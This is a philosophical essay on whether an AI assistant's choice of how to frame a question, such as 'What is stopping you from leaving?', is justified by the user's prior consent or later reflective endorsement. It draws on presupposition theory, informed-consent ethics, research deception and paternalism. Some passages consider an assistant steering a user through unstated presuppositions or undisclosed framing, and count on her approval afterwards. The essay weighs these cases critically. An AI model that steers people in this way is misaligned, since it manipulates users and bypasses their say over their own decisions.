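# Prior Consent and Later Reflective Endorsement as Tests of a Question's Frame

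## What a question's frame is, and the two tests of it

The frame of a question is everything the question fixes before anyone answers it. It has four parts: the presuppositions (what the question takes for granted), the answers on offer, the wording, and what the question makes salient (prominent in the answerer's mind). The asker chooses these, and the answerer has to work with them, usually without having had a say. When an AI system asks the question, it can justify its choice of frame to the person answering in two obvious ways. She may have agreed to the frame before answering, which is prior consent, or she may approve of it after answering and thinking it over, which is later reflective endorsement.

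Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "I have been thinking about leaving my job." The assistant could reply with any of these:

- (A) "What is stopping you from leaving?"
- (B) "What would make it worth staying?"
- (C) "What are you weighing?"

Each is an ordinary, friendly thing to say, and few people would notice a frame in any of them.

### The parts of a frame

Even an open question offers a set of answers, though the set is easy to overlook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions, many theorists identify a simple question with a set of propositions (or a function involving them), namely its answers. In "Is it the pay or the manager?", the answers appear in the wording. Question (A) also has a set of answers, all of them obstacles. "The mortgage" is one. "I like the people I work with" is in the set only if the user treats her affection for her colleagues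 as an obstacle.

A presupposition is something that someone asking a question takes for granted and that a direct answer leaves unchallenged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many words and constructions that introduce presuppositions, including "stop" and "continue", "before" and "after", "know", and descriptions such as "the Prime Minister". These presuppositions usually remain when a statement is turned into a question. Someone who asks "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" takes for granted that somebody stole the tarts, without claiming that the knave did. The answer "no" denies that it was the knave but leaves unchallenged the assumption that the tarts were stolen.

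A question with a false presupposition has no unambiguous direct answer, as Duží and Číhalová (2015) point out in *Questions, Answers, and Presuppositions*. If someone who still enjoys her work is asked "When did you stop enjoying the work?", any date she gives will be wrong. To say something true, she has to reject the question's presupposition.

Salience works differently, since it shifts attention without committing anyone to a claim. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher Lewis (1979) imagines talking in a room where a cat called Bruce is running around, so "the cat" means Bruce. Lewis then talks for a few sentences about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, and by the end "the cat" means Albert, even though Bruce is still in the room. Questions can shift attention between considerations in the same way. The user is thinking about obstacles after (A) and possible improvements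 after (B), but the considerations she isn't thinking about still exist.

A doctor can present the same information about an operation as a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of mortality. A patient who would consent under one description and refuse under the other is subject to a framing effect. In *Consent's Been Framed*, a paper on whether such consent is valid, Chwang takes a strict definition from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Under this definition, a framing effect occurs when a person would express different preferences towards the same option, on the same information, depending only on whether the information appears as a gain or a loss. A shop can likewise describe the same price difference as a discount for cash or a surcharge for credit. Chwang also allows a broader sense in which the two descriptions need not differ as gain and loss. In that sense, which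 suits questions better, a framing effect is any change in someone's answer or choice that comes only from how the asker phrases the same information or question.

Questions (A) and (B) do not stand in this relation, because they request different things. A user who answers "the mortgage" to (A) and "a different manager" to (B) has given two answers to two questions and contradicted herself nowhere. The patient who switches between 90% survival and 10% mortality is, on Chwang's view, plainly irrational. Yet the choice between (A) and (B) could matter just as much. Ten minutes spent listing obstacles and ten minutes spent listing improvements could end in different decisions, with every step along the way reasonable. Findings about equivalent descriptions therefore carry over to such questions only with care. (A nearer match for the survival and mortality pair would be (A) beside "What is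 keeping you there?" Both ask why the user has not left, but "stopping" suggests a barrier and "keeping" can suggest an attachment.)

### How a presupposition gets in, and how to keep it out

A presupposition can take hold without anyone agreeing to it. Lewis compares a conversation to a baseball game: each has a running score that determines which moves are correct. In a conversation, the score includes whatever the speakers are presupposing. A batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of four has broken the rules, and the score does not change to make his walk correct. But when a speaker says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition "springs into existence" at that moment, so long as the others tacitly acquiesce. Lewis calls this the rule of accommodation, and it holds other things being equal and within certain limits.

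Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, explains how this can happen. Common ground is the background that the parties to a conversation share. A proposition belongs to it when all of them accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he can tell that Alice is treating this as shared background, and he assumes that she knows whether she has one. So he comes to believe it, and it becomes shared. Bob may still reject what Alice said, because the sister can take a bus or the meeting is important, but that Alice has a sister stays in the common ground.

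Acceptance, in Stalnaker's sense, is broader than belief. People sometimes accept a claim for the sake of argument, or to keep matters simple. A user may go along with (A) without believing that she wants to leave, and the assistant's next reply may then build on a wish she does not have. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties presuppose different things, and he notes that they may not notice the difference.

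Alice is the authority on her own sister in the airport example, but in the job example the assistant is no authority on what the user wants. Even so, the user may not object if (A) gets her wrong. In *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, the linguist von Fintel (2006) describes two circumstances in which hearers let a presupposition pass, and both could easily apply to her. First, hearers may have no view of their own on the point and trust the speaker to know. Someone still undecided about her job may have no view of her own about what she wants, and a fluent assistant can seem to have read her correctly. Second, hearers may find the point irrelevant to their concerns and care more about a smooth conversation. Asking a question adds some pressure because, as the philosopher Habgood-Coote observes, it calls for a response.

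She can still object. In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, Yablo tests for presuppositions with the reply "hey, wait a minute", which he adapts from von Fintel's *Would you Believe It?* (2004); the idea seems to go back to Shanon in 1976. If a friend says "I'm picking my guru up at the airport", you can sensibly answer that you didn't know he had a guru, because he presupposed it. It would be silly to answer that you didn't know he was going to the airport, because that is what he was asserting.

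Said aloud, the same reply also blocks accommodation, because the hearer is no longer acquiescing. Unfortunately, the reply comes most readily when a presupposition is surprising, such as the existence of a guru, and that is when hearers need it least. Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron note in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?* that controversial or surprising information resists accommodation anyway. Hearers are left accepting the unremarkable presuppositions without noticing them.

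### What the three questions take for granted

"Hey, wait a minute, who said I wanted to leave?" is a good reply to (A), because the question implies that the user would leave if nothing were in the way. It also suggests that something is in the way, though linguists disagree about how firmly a question beginning with "what" or "who" commits the asker to there being an answer. The user can reply "nothing", but that is risky because it denies the obstacle without challenging the supposed wish to leave. The user then appears to have no reason for still being there.

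(B) leans towards staying in what it makes salient, but towards leaving in what it presupposes. "What would make it worth staying?" implies that staying is not worth it as things stand, and the answers it allows are mostly changes to the job. That leaves little to say for a user who may have to leave because her partner has found work in another city, or for one who rather likes the job and was only wondering aloud.

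(C) names neither outcome, so it has the advantage of presupposing less than (A) or (B) about which way the user is inclined. But it presupposes more about how she is thinking, because weighing means setting at least two considerations against each other and not yet having finished. A user who handed in her notice this morning is not weighing anything, and nor is one who is daydreaming. Another may think that she owes it to her team to see the year out, whatever the reasons for leaving sooner. Asking her "What are you weighing?" treats that obligation as one consideration among several.

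The user's own sentence was also slanted, because she spoke of leaving rather than of whether to stay. That drew attention to leaving before the assistant replied, so it is partly fair to defend (A) as merely following her lead. But thinking about leaving doesn't amount to wanting to leave, and (A) ignores the difference.

### Why a frame needs justifying

An asker cannot remove a question's frame, though it would be sensible to do so if it were possible. If a question is, or at least determines, a set of possible answers, then someone who has settled nothing about what would count as an answer has not asked a question. Even "What's on your mind?" assumes that the person has something on their mind.

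Answerers often can't see a question's frame, so they can't protect themselves by saying "wait a minute". Von Fintel writes that accommodation happens "quietly and without fuss", and a user who hears only (A) can't compare it with (B) to see what (A) left out.

This does not make frames bad. *Scorekeeping in a Therapeutic Language Game* applies Lewis's model to talking therapies and argues that these therapies work by changing the conversational score, in particular through accommodation. On that account, a therapist's question might help because it brings in an assumption that the client had not made. (A) might help a user in the same way if they have wanted to go for years and never admitted it. Lewis also mentions a less kindly case, in which two debaters each try to get the opponent to presuppose parts of the debater's own case. Accommodation occurs in both cases, so it cannot by itself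 show which frames are acceptable. The answerer's own verdict is a natural test, but it is hard to decide when to ask for it.

### The two tests on a timeline

| Moment | In the job example | What the user can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | She has mentioned leaving; the assistant has not replied | A frame that the assistant describes to her in advance |
| At the question | She has heard (A) and has not answered | The frame as she meets it |
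| After the answer | She has said "the mortgage" | Her first impression of the exchange |
| After reflection | Days or months later, she thinks back over the conversation | The frame, with her answer and what followed in view |

A frame passes the test of prior consent if the answerer agrees to it before she answers within it. The assistant might offer to talk either about what is holding her back or about what would improve the job, and ask (A) only if she picks the first. She might also have settled this earlier with a standing instruction. Her last chance to consent is after she hears the question and before she answers it.

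Silence at that point is not enough to show consent. Under Lewis's rule of accommodation, a presupposition can enter a conversation whether or not the hearer notices it, and people don't agree to what they haven't noticed. If an asker treated accommodation as consent, almost every frame would pass the test.

A frame passes the test of later reflective endorsement if the answerer approves of it after answering and thinking it over. Saying "good question" straight after answering is not enough, because she has not yet reflected. She must approve of the frame itself, so being satisfied with how things turned out is not enough either. A user may be delighted that she resigned and still judge that (A) pushed her, or regret resigning and still think that somebody needed to ask (A).

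Of the two tests, only prior consent can stop a question from being asked, because later endorsement comes after it. But a user who looks back knows what it was like to think within the frame and where the frame led, which she could not have known at the start. That experience is also a reason to distrust her verdict, since answering (A) may have helped make her a person who approves of (A). Her approval would then be an adaptive endorsement.

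## The case for asking the answerer first

"What is stopping you from leaving?" is a presumptuous question to ask someone who has only mentioned thinking about leaving. If she has just said "help me work out what's holding me back", asking the same question is a way of giving her the help she requested. The only difference is that she has now agreed to the assumption behind the question.

Consent works this way in medicine too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing something to her under a certain description, and a substantial intervention without that consent is impermissible. One rationale is that requiring consent protects patients, who usually know their own good better than their doctors do and care about it more. Another is that it respects patients' autonomy, meaning their governance of their own lives. Autonomy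 seems to explain why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion, even when the refusal endangers the patient.

Both rationales apply to questions like (A), since the user knows better than the assistant whether she wants to leave, and they are discussing her life. Consent matters less for trivial interventions. A doctor needs consent for a testicular exam but hardly needs it to look at a mole on the patient's cheek from across the desk. Similarly, an assistant hardly needs consent to ask "Would you like that as a list?", although that question also has a frame.

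The best time to ask the user's permission is before asking the question, when she has not yet started listing obstacles and can say no in a few seconds. Once she has heard (A), refusing means correcting the assistant's picture of her. If she has already answered "the mortgage", she also has to take back her answer, and the assistant may already be explaining how to refinance. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, argues that seeking forgiveness afterwards differs from seeking permission because it leaves no room to decline. Someone who learns after an experiment that the researchers deceived her can understand, forgive or tolerate it, but she can no longer consent or refuse.

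Um adds that researchers need the agreement of the particular person they are studying, and she may refuse for no good reason. They wrong her if they deceive her because most people wouldn't mind. By the same argument, an assistant would still have to ask the particular user it is talking to, even if it had excellent evidence that most users are glad of (A).

The user can consent to a frame before she knows what it is like to think within it, so she can agree to (A) without knowing where it will lead. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right, and argues that the person giving it has to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. She doesn't have to know what the experience will be like. If she did, nobody could consent to having sex for the first time.

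This account requires that she have a right to waive, and a right not to have things presupposed about her is less obvious than a right not to be pricked with a needle. Um defends a right not to be deceived, but an assistant that sincerely believes the user wants to leave her job is not deceiving her. The defender of prior consent therefore needs the broader claim that people are entitled to a say in what others take for granted about them. That seems plausible when the subject is whether to leave a job, though the entitlement is surely weaker than the right over one's own body.

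### Answering is not consenting

The assistant can't tell from the user's answer to (A) whether she consents to the question. She could have said "wait a minute" instead of "the mortgage", but a user might say "the mortgage" because she longs to leave or because she is humouring the assistant.

She also has to understand that she is giving consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes a woman who thinks she is proposing a kiss to a man who thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough. If he says yes, he has not consented to a kiss. Likewise, a user who says "the mortgage" thinks she is describing her finances, and it hasn't occurred to her that she is authorising an assumption about what she wants.

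Answering can amount to consent, because a user may notice what (A) assumes, know that she could easily object, and decide to go along with it. But the assistant sees the same two-word answer whether or not she has done this.

### What valid consent to a frame requires

Valid consent to a frame has four requirements:

- The asker discloses what the question takes for granted and what it leaves out.
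- Both sides understand this in the same way.
- The answerer is free to refuse.
- The asker has another question to offer, so that refusing doesn't cost her the conversation.

For (A), the assistant's request might be:

> "I'd like to ask what is stopping you from leaving. That question assumes you want to leave, which you haven't said, and it would get us talking about obstacles rather than anything you like about the job. I could ask how the job has been lately instead, or we can drop the subject. Which would you prefer?"

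(A) also assumes, for example, that the user has a job and that leaving is up to her. Consent to a blood test raises the same problem of how much to disclose, since a doctor could describe the test in endless detail, down to the speed and direction of the needle. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that the patient must understand the parts that would violate his rights if he hadn't agreed, namely that a needle goes in and blood comes out. Similarly, someone asking a question must disclose the assumptions that the answerer hasn't made herself and might reject. The user has mentioned her job, but she has never said that she wants to leave it.

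The two sides can agree on the words and still misunderstand each other. In one of the paper's examples, a patient, Vincent, agrees to a needle in his arm, picturing an ordinary syringe. The doctor uses a biopsy needle so wide that he would have refused it. Similarly, a user who agrees to discuss what is stopping her might be thinking of savings and notice periods, while the assistant intends to ask about fear of failure. Vincent's doctor plausibly did nothing wrong, provided she had no reason to suspect his mistake. But if the user starts talking about her savings, the assistant has reason to suspect a misunderstanding and should explain what it meant. Doctors have a similar duty to try again when they find that a patient has misunderstood an important risk.

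How free people are to refuse depends on what happens to them if they do. In a commentary on *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, Schrag describes psychology courses that require students to take part in experiments or write an extra paper. The students know how unpleasant a paper is but may know little about the experiments, so Schrag doubts that their consent is fully voluntary. An assistant would put the user in a similar position if it refused to help with a resignation letter until she answered (A).

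### Three forms of consent

The most demanding form is consent to each question. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who are unsure about changing a habit, includes something close to this. Counsellors often ask permission before raising a topic or giving advice, with questions such as "Would it be all right if we talked about your drinking?" This is courteous and gives the client a chance to say no. But the permission covers only the topic, which can be framed in many ways. A client who agrees to talk about drinking has not agreed to be asked "What is stopping you from cutting down?", which is much the same question as (A).

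A user can also give standing consent to a style of questioning, such as "Be blunt with me about my career, but don't assume I want to quit." This saves a lot of asking, but it covers only what she described. Um gives the example of poker, whose players agree to mislead each other about their cards, so bluffing is honest play but hiding a card up a sleeve is not. Similarly, this user hasn't agreed to blunt questions about her marriage, even if the conversation drifts there. She can also change her mind, as in medicine, where a refusal counts even if the patient has agreed many times before.

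General consent covers frames the asker will not disclose. An asker might want such consent when disclosure would defeat the question's purpose. Suppose the assistant asks "What will you do on your first Monday after leaving?" to see whether the user sounds relieved. If it explains this first, she will probably start monitoring how she sounds.

Psychologists face this problem when an experiment requires deceiving participants. The philosopher Alan Soble discussed it in *Deception in Social Science Research* (1978), and Patry sets out and criticises his options in *Informed Consent and Deception in Psychological Research* (2001). Stanley Milgram sought consent afterwards for experiments in which participants wrongly believed they were giving someone electric shocks. Soble concluded that Milgram had wronged the 1.3% who later expressed disapproval. That is a small share of an experiment, but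 1.3% of an assistant's million users would be 13,000 people. Researchers could instead ask a group of stand-ins beforehand and proceed if 95% of them would agree. Patry objects that this risks wronging the remaining 5%.

With prior general consent, people agree in advance that researchers may deceive them, without learning how. Soble's proposal adds a proxy, such as a relative, who learns the details. Volunteers would join a pool for, say, a year and choose whether to accept deceptive experiments, and the proxies would assess the risks. But Soble would not tell the volunteers that only those who accepted deception could be deceived. Patry reasonably objects that this deceives them about what their consent does, and would keep the rest of the scheme. Proxies are also fallible. In one study Patry cites, 31% of them agreed to an experiment they thought their relatives would have refused.

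Clarke, in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, prefers to leave the decision with the participant. A trusted relative, "Aunt Mabel", hears the full details of the experiment and advises the participant, who can follow her advice or not. Clarke calls this indirect consent, and it resembles buying an unfamiliar food because a regulator has approved it. A friend could vet an assistant's undisclosed questions in the same way, though this would take a lot of effort for a conversation about work. Clarke also suggests that institutions could advise which kinds of people an experiment would suit.

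Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) recommend a simpler approach, "authorized deception", in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*. Researchers tell participants that parts of the study have been deliberately misdescribed, that an independent committee has checked the description of the major risks, and that they will explain afterwards. An assistant might say, "Some of my questions will assume things about you, and I won't point them out until we've finished."

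Um thinks such consent is promising but too abstract, and suggests two ways to make it more specific. The first is to list the possibilities without saying which one applies, as when a researcher says that a pill may be either active medication or sugar. The assistant could tell the user that it will ask either what is stopping her or what would make it worth staying, and go ahead only if she is happy with both. The second is to name the area in which deception may occur, as in "I may take things for granted about your work, but not about your family." Both improve on the general version because the user can refuse the particular thing she would mind.

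Schrag would still object to the deception itself, on the grounds that consenting to a wrong doesn't make it right, just as enslaving people wrongs them even if they agreed to it. Um holds that someone who waives the right not to be deceived in some area may not be wronged by deception there. But this disagreement matters only if the assistant presupposes something it believes to be false, and most frames don't involve this.

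### Spoiling the question or planting the assumption

Soble recognised that a warning might make participants suspicious and so spoil the experiment. Miller and colleagues describe two studies that tested this. In the first, Holmes and Bennett warned one group of psychology students that psychologists occasionally use deception. They then told this group and an unwarned group to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks, which never came. The groups did not differ in reported anxiety, pulse or breathing. In the second, Wiener and Erker gave 68 undergraduates transcripts from a rape trial and told them either the true verdict or a false one. Half had read that they might be "purposefully misinformed", but the warning did not affect how they assigned responsibility.

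These results are encouraging but weak evidence. As Miller and colleagues point out, psychology students may expect deception even without a warning. A study of 68 people could also easily miss a modest effect. More importantly, warning people that something may be false is much vaguer than telling them what (A) assumes. The studies therefore support general consent more than full disclosure.

*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises a related worry, that people who consent to unspecified deception will try to guess what the researchers have misdescribed. A user who knows that some questions contain hidden assumptions might look for them too. This could ruin the data in an experiment, but it could be an advantage in a conversation meant to help her think, because people rarely object to assumptions they haven't noticed.

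Disclosure could also plant the assumption. The request for (A) mentions wanting to leave, and a user who had never considered whether she wanted to may begin to wonder. But the request leaves the matter open, so she can say "I don't", whereas after (A) she would have to interrupt. The request therefore avoids the presupposition, but it still brings the idea of wanting to leave to her mind.

How much this matters depends on what the assistant would otherwise have said. (A) would have put the same idea in her mind, and less openly. "How has the job been lately?" would not have done so, and a user who turns (A) down in favour of that question has already heard the suggestion. If the assistant has no particular reason to think that she wants to leave, it would do better to ask the plainer question and skip the request. (The wording of the request might also influence whether she agrees, which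 is a separate difficulty.)

### Consent fatigue

The request for (A) uses 60 words to introduce a six-word question. Ten such requests would add 600 words to a conversation, and few users would read the tenth as carefully as the first.

 

Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that American law has come to rely more and more on consent while people have lost faith in what much of that consent is worth. Consent means less when someone is under pressure or poorly informed, but it is practical only if it is easy enough to obtain, so fields that need a lot of it, such as online contracting, face pressure to lower the standard. Levinson and Pozen cite an experiment in which 98% of people registering for a fake social network failed to notice that they were signing away their firstborn children. They also quote a legal restatement, according to which clicking "I Accept" conveys, at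 best, "I know I am agreeing to something, but I don't know to what."

Requests about frames could avoid some of the causes of this decline. People accept online terms partly because they would otherwise have to go without the service, whereas a user who refuses (A) gets a different question. Sixty words are also much easier to read than a privacy policy. But the number of requests would be as much of a problem in conversation as it is online.

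The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed treating consumers as giving "blanket assent" to any standard terms that are not unreasonable or indecent, without pretending that they have read the terms. A user could likewise agree to any reasonable question, which is roughly how people treat their friends. But her protection would then depend on whether the questions were reasonable, and someone else would have to judge that.

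Asking for consent less often is more promising. An assistant can choose questions that presuppose little, rely on standing consent for its general style, and ask for explicit consent only before questions like (A), which assume something important that the user hasn't said about herself. The assistant still has to decide, without her consent, which frames are important enough to ask about.

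## The case for judging the frame afterwards

An asker cannot describe some questions in advance without, in effect, asking them. Suppose the user has complained for weeks about her pay and her hours, and the assistant suspects that the trouble lies elsewhere. It could ask:

- (D) "Are you tired of the work, or tired of being the person everyone relies on?"

The user has never separated the two. She once turned down a better-paid job without quite knowing why, and (D) may explain it, because the new job came with a bigger team to look after.

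To get valid consent beforehand, the assistant would have to disclose that (D) distinguishes being tired of the work from being tired of being needed. Once she knows this distinction, asking the question adds little. A vaguer request, such as "May I ask something that might be off the mark?", lets her refuse but gives her no way to tell whether the frame is good.

She can judge the distinction after trying it on her own working week. It may explain a great deal, or she may find that (D) misleads her because it presupposes that she is tired when she is actually bored.

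None of this invalidates her prior consent, but permitting a question is different from judging it. A diner can order a dish she has never tasted, but she needs to taste it before she can review it.

*Paternalism* (1972), by Gerald Dworkin, quotes a passage in which John Stuart Mill generally trusts people to judge their own interests, but only when their judgment rests on actual experience, especially present experience. His exception concerns people who bind themselves irrevocably to something far in the future. A user who agrees to a question can change her mind a sentence later, so the exception does not undermine her consent. But Mill's emphasis on experience does support giving more weight to what she thinks of the question after she has experienced it.

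### From a parent's wager to a theory of consent

Dworkin was writing about paternalism, which is roughly interference with someone's liberty for that person's own good. He suggested thinking of parental paternalism as a wager that the child will eventually recognise the wisdom of the restrictions, and he called this "future-oriented consent". He meant it as a limit on what parents may impose.

Dworkin was much warier of applying the idea to adults. Some philosophers had argued that interfering with an irrational adult does not really oppose his will, because it carries out what he would want if he were fully rational. Dworkin saw no gain in disguising interference this way. He asked instead which restrictions fully rational adults would accept in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own lapses.

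One of Dworkin's examples shows why the retrospective version is tempting. A man knows the risks of driving without a seat belt but thinks fastening it is too much bother. If he were badly hurt in a crash, he would presumably look back and admit that the bother was small. Dworkin points out that this is a prediction about how the man will value something, as well as about what will happen to him, and that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values. An assistant makes the same kind of prediction when it expects the user to be glad it asked (A), "What is stopping you from leaving?"

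In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) presents a general theory, covering adults, that bases the justification of paternalism on actual consent and accepts consent given after the fact. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter's condition is met if the person explicitly consents before or after the interference, or is afterwards disposed to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information.

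That last clause favors the person who interferes, because the other person never has to say anything. Carter's condition is met if a user would approve of (D) if asked, even if nobody asks her. This makes sense, since the quality of a question hardly depends on whether anyone sends a follow-up message. But it also lets an asker claim approval that the user never expressed.

### Chwang's argument from symmetry

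Van De Veer and other critics attacked Carter's theory, and philosophers largely gave up on the idea. Chwang (2009) tried to revive it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. Everyone accepts that consent beforehand can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Chwang argues that each of the objections to consent afterwards applies just as well to consent beforehand, so if they don't defeat prior consent, they can't defeat subsequent consent either.

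The objection about rosy memory is the easiest to answer. Adults tend to forget the unpleasant parts of their schooldays, or to dismiss childhood suffering as unimportant, and so they approve too readily of what their teachers did. Chwang replies that people also view the future too favourably, as when someone agrees to an operation without dwelling on the recovery. In both cases the person ignores relevant facts, which discredits uninformed consent whether it is given before or after the event. Even if memory distorted consent more than anticipation does, he says, that would be a reason to restrict subsequent consent to cases where memory isn't distorting it.

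The objection is weaker still for written conversations, because a user can usually scroll up and read what the assistant asked her in March, whereas nobody has a complete record of their childhood.

A more serious objection is that nobody can consent to what has already happened. Van De Veer argues that a person who has a right keeps it until she gives it up, and he finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how giving it up on Friday could affect what someone did to her on Monday. Such an effect seems to require causes that work backwards in time.

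Chwang answers that consent gets its moral force from an attitude of not minding, meaning that the person gives up any claim to complain or be compensated. People can plainly take that attitude to something that has already happened. He compares Monday's act depending on Friday's attitude to a bank loan, where a borrower can get money today because of repayments she will make later.

The loan comparison is limited because the bank lends based on a forecast that already exists on the day of the loan. Chwang accepts this and uses it in his answer to the next objection, that the approval may never come. Lightning might strike the person first, and it seems odd for the morality of an act to depend on whether it does.

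Here Chwang distinguishes judging an act by what actually happens from judging it by what the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose a surgeon operates because somebody has tricked her into believing that the patient agreed, when he had refused. If actual facts decide, she loses her justification through bad luck, just as someone counting on later approval loses theirs when lightning strikes. If reasonable expectations decide, the surgeon acted permissibly, and so did the person who had excellent grounds to expect approval. On either view, prior consent and later approval are equally vulnerable to bad luck.

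This is a good reply to the claim that later consent can *never* justify anything, but it does less to show how often later consent will. A surgeon who has just heard a patient say yes has far better evidence of consent than one who is guessing what the patient will say next month. Chwang admits that later consent may always be less certain than prior consent, and that if so, expecting it will often not be enough to justify acting. An assistant that relies on later approval can only predict that approval when it asks the question.

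His own example of a safe prediction is Mill's pedestrian, who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. If somebody grabs him, he will almost certainly not mind afterwards. But *Weak Paternalism*, a discussion of Mill, points out that grabbing him would not become wrong if he later condemned it. If so, his ignorance of the danger justifies grabbing him, and his later approval is merely what one would expect once he learns that the bridge was unsafe.

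Chwang applies the same strategy to changes of mind, which Kasachkoff had raised against subsequent consent, and to brainwashing, where he says that what matters is how the consent came about. One difference between prior and subsequent consent seems to remain. Um points out that only a request made beforehand leaves room to decline, and no version of the rosy memory or lightning cases mirrors this.

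### Being glad and not minding

Kasachkoff's paper of 1994 has the title *Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?*, and Chwang objects to the word "gratitude". He thinks critics have refuted the claim that later gratitude justifies an act and wrongly supposed that they have refuted subsequent consent. (The defenders helped to cause the confusion: Dworkin wrote of what a child will come to "welcome", and Carter of approval.)

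Gratitude involves wanting the thing to have happened, but consent doesn't. Someone may agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing she were going to her own. Chwang describes how a graduate student cited a draft of his paper and asked him for permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to see it cited, but he told the student he didn't mind.

People can also be glad of something without consenting to it. In Van De Veer's example, a gang knocks a man out, so he misses a flight that later explodes and kills everyone on board. He is delighted to have missed it, but the gang still had no right to hit him. In Chwang's example, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, not knowing that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled inside. The owner can be glad that the bag is gone and still expect the prankster to pay for it.

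(A) can resemble the prankster's case. A user who answers it, resigns and ends up in a job she loves can still say, "You assumed I wanted to leave, and I hadn't said so." Her happiness shows that leaving suited her, but the assistant had no evidence of that when it asked. For a leading question, the nearest equivalent to demanding compensation is to hold it against the asker or tell the assistant not to do it again.

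The possible verdicts come apart in several ways:

| What she says months later | Glad of the result? | Minds the question? | Endorses the frame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm glad I left, but you shouldn't have assumed I wanted to." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I'd have preferred another question, but no harm done." | Perhaps | No | No |
| "Leaving was a mistake, but somebody needed to ask me that." | No | No | Yes |
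| "I don't remember what you asked." | Perhaps | She has no view | No |

Chwang's notion of subsequent consent covers both users who would have preferred another question and users who think somebody needed to ask this one. Later reflective endorsement covers only the second group. A user who has forgotten the question gives neither, because, as Chwang notes, having no attitude to something is different from not minding it.

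An asker who wants only to avoid blame for (A) could settle for the person asked not minding it. But an asker who claims that (A) was a good way to put the matter needs that person's endorsement, and Chwang's argument doesn't show that endorsement justifies anything. If anything, he warns against relying on it, because warm approval can hide a complaint the person never gave up.

### What later approval cannot repair

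Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, thinks that even genuinely not minding something afterwards comes too late to undo the wrong. In her example, a patient needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun says the surgeon has still seriously wronged him.

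Chwang could reply that the case doesn't separate gratitude from consent, because this patient is grateful. Sun therefore changes the case so that the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and no longer minds after a few years. On Chwang's view, the surgery would then turn out to have been permissible. Sun finds this implausible, and it is, because the surgeon heard the patient refuse, even though the patient's anger later faded.

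Dougherty's *Fickle Consent* gives a gentler example. Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear and then loses his nerve on the day. It would be wrong for the friend to go ahead, even though the friend knows that Alfred always regains his courage afterwards and will say that the piercing would have been fine.

Sun's patient and Alfred both refused, though, and a user who has merely mentioned thinking about leaving has refused nothing. These cases show that expected approval cannot override a refusal. They leave open whether it can help when the person has said nothing either way, which is the usual situation when an assistant picks a question. Sun also limits her argument to serious interventions on the body, and she allows that brushing past someone on a crowded bus calls for much less. Most questions are closer to the bus than to the operating table. (Chwang himself accepts that in sexual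 matters a refusal outweighs consent given at other times.)

One can also accept Chwang's whole argument and still blame the person who relied on later consent. Suppose a doctor could easily have asked a patient before treating her, but goes ahead because she expects the patient to approve afterwards. Even if the patient does approve, and her approval makes the treatment permissible, the doctor was only guessing when she acted, and she exposed her patient to an unreasonable risk of being treated without respect. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone is to blame for much the same reason.

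This seems right, and it applies directly to (A). The assistant could have asked "Would it help to talk about what's holding you back?" in a few seconds, so it has no good excuse for relying on her forgiveness. The argument is weaker against (D), because informed consent to (D) was never really available. Even so, the assistant could have asked whether she was willing to hear a question that might not fit. It would then have had her permission to try, and could have learned from her later verdict whether the attempt was a good one.

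Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, makes a broader complaint about laws that restrict people's voluntary choices for their own good. He argues that even the best attempts to justify such laws by consent rely on the claim that the restriction benefits people, and that policymakers should openly weigh this benefit against the lost liberty. "You'll thank me later" often appeals to consent in the same way while relying on a claim about benefit. If the assistant's real reason for asking (A) is that the user needs a push, it should openly argue that the push is justified.

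But later approval is more than a sign of benefit. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch separates two concerns that are both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say, and nonalienation is living in accordance with what one deeply cares about. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter for nonalienation even though it cannot give anyone the final say. Later endorsement seems similar, in that it can show that (D) fitted what the user cares about but can't give her a say over whether the assistant asked it.

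### Better off, as judged by which self?

Outside moral philosophy, the best-known appeal to people's own verdicts comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He and the economist Richard Thaler popularised nudges, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forbidding anything. Their standard is that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level directs attention to it, roughly as question (B), "What would make it worth staying?", directs attention to improvements.

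The standard is appealing because it stops the people who run the cafeteria from substituting their own idea of a good lunch. But it measures whether people are better off, and the user who loves her new job is better off in her own judgment while still objecting to (A). To test a frame, one would have to ask her to judge the question as well as her life since.

Sunstein has also acknowledged that people may be content with the results of either of two nudges. A user might leave after hearing (A) and be happy she left, but she might instead have stayed if she had heard (B) and been happy she stayed. Both questions would pass, so the standard gives the assistant no reason to prefer one.

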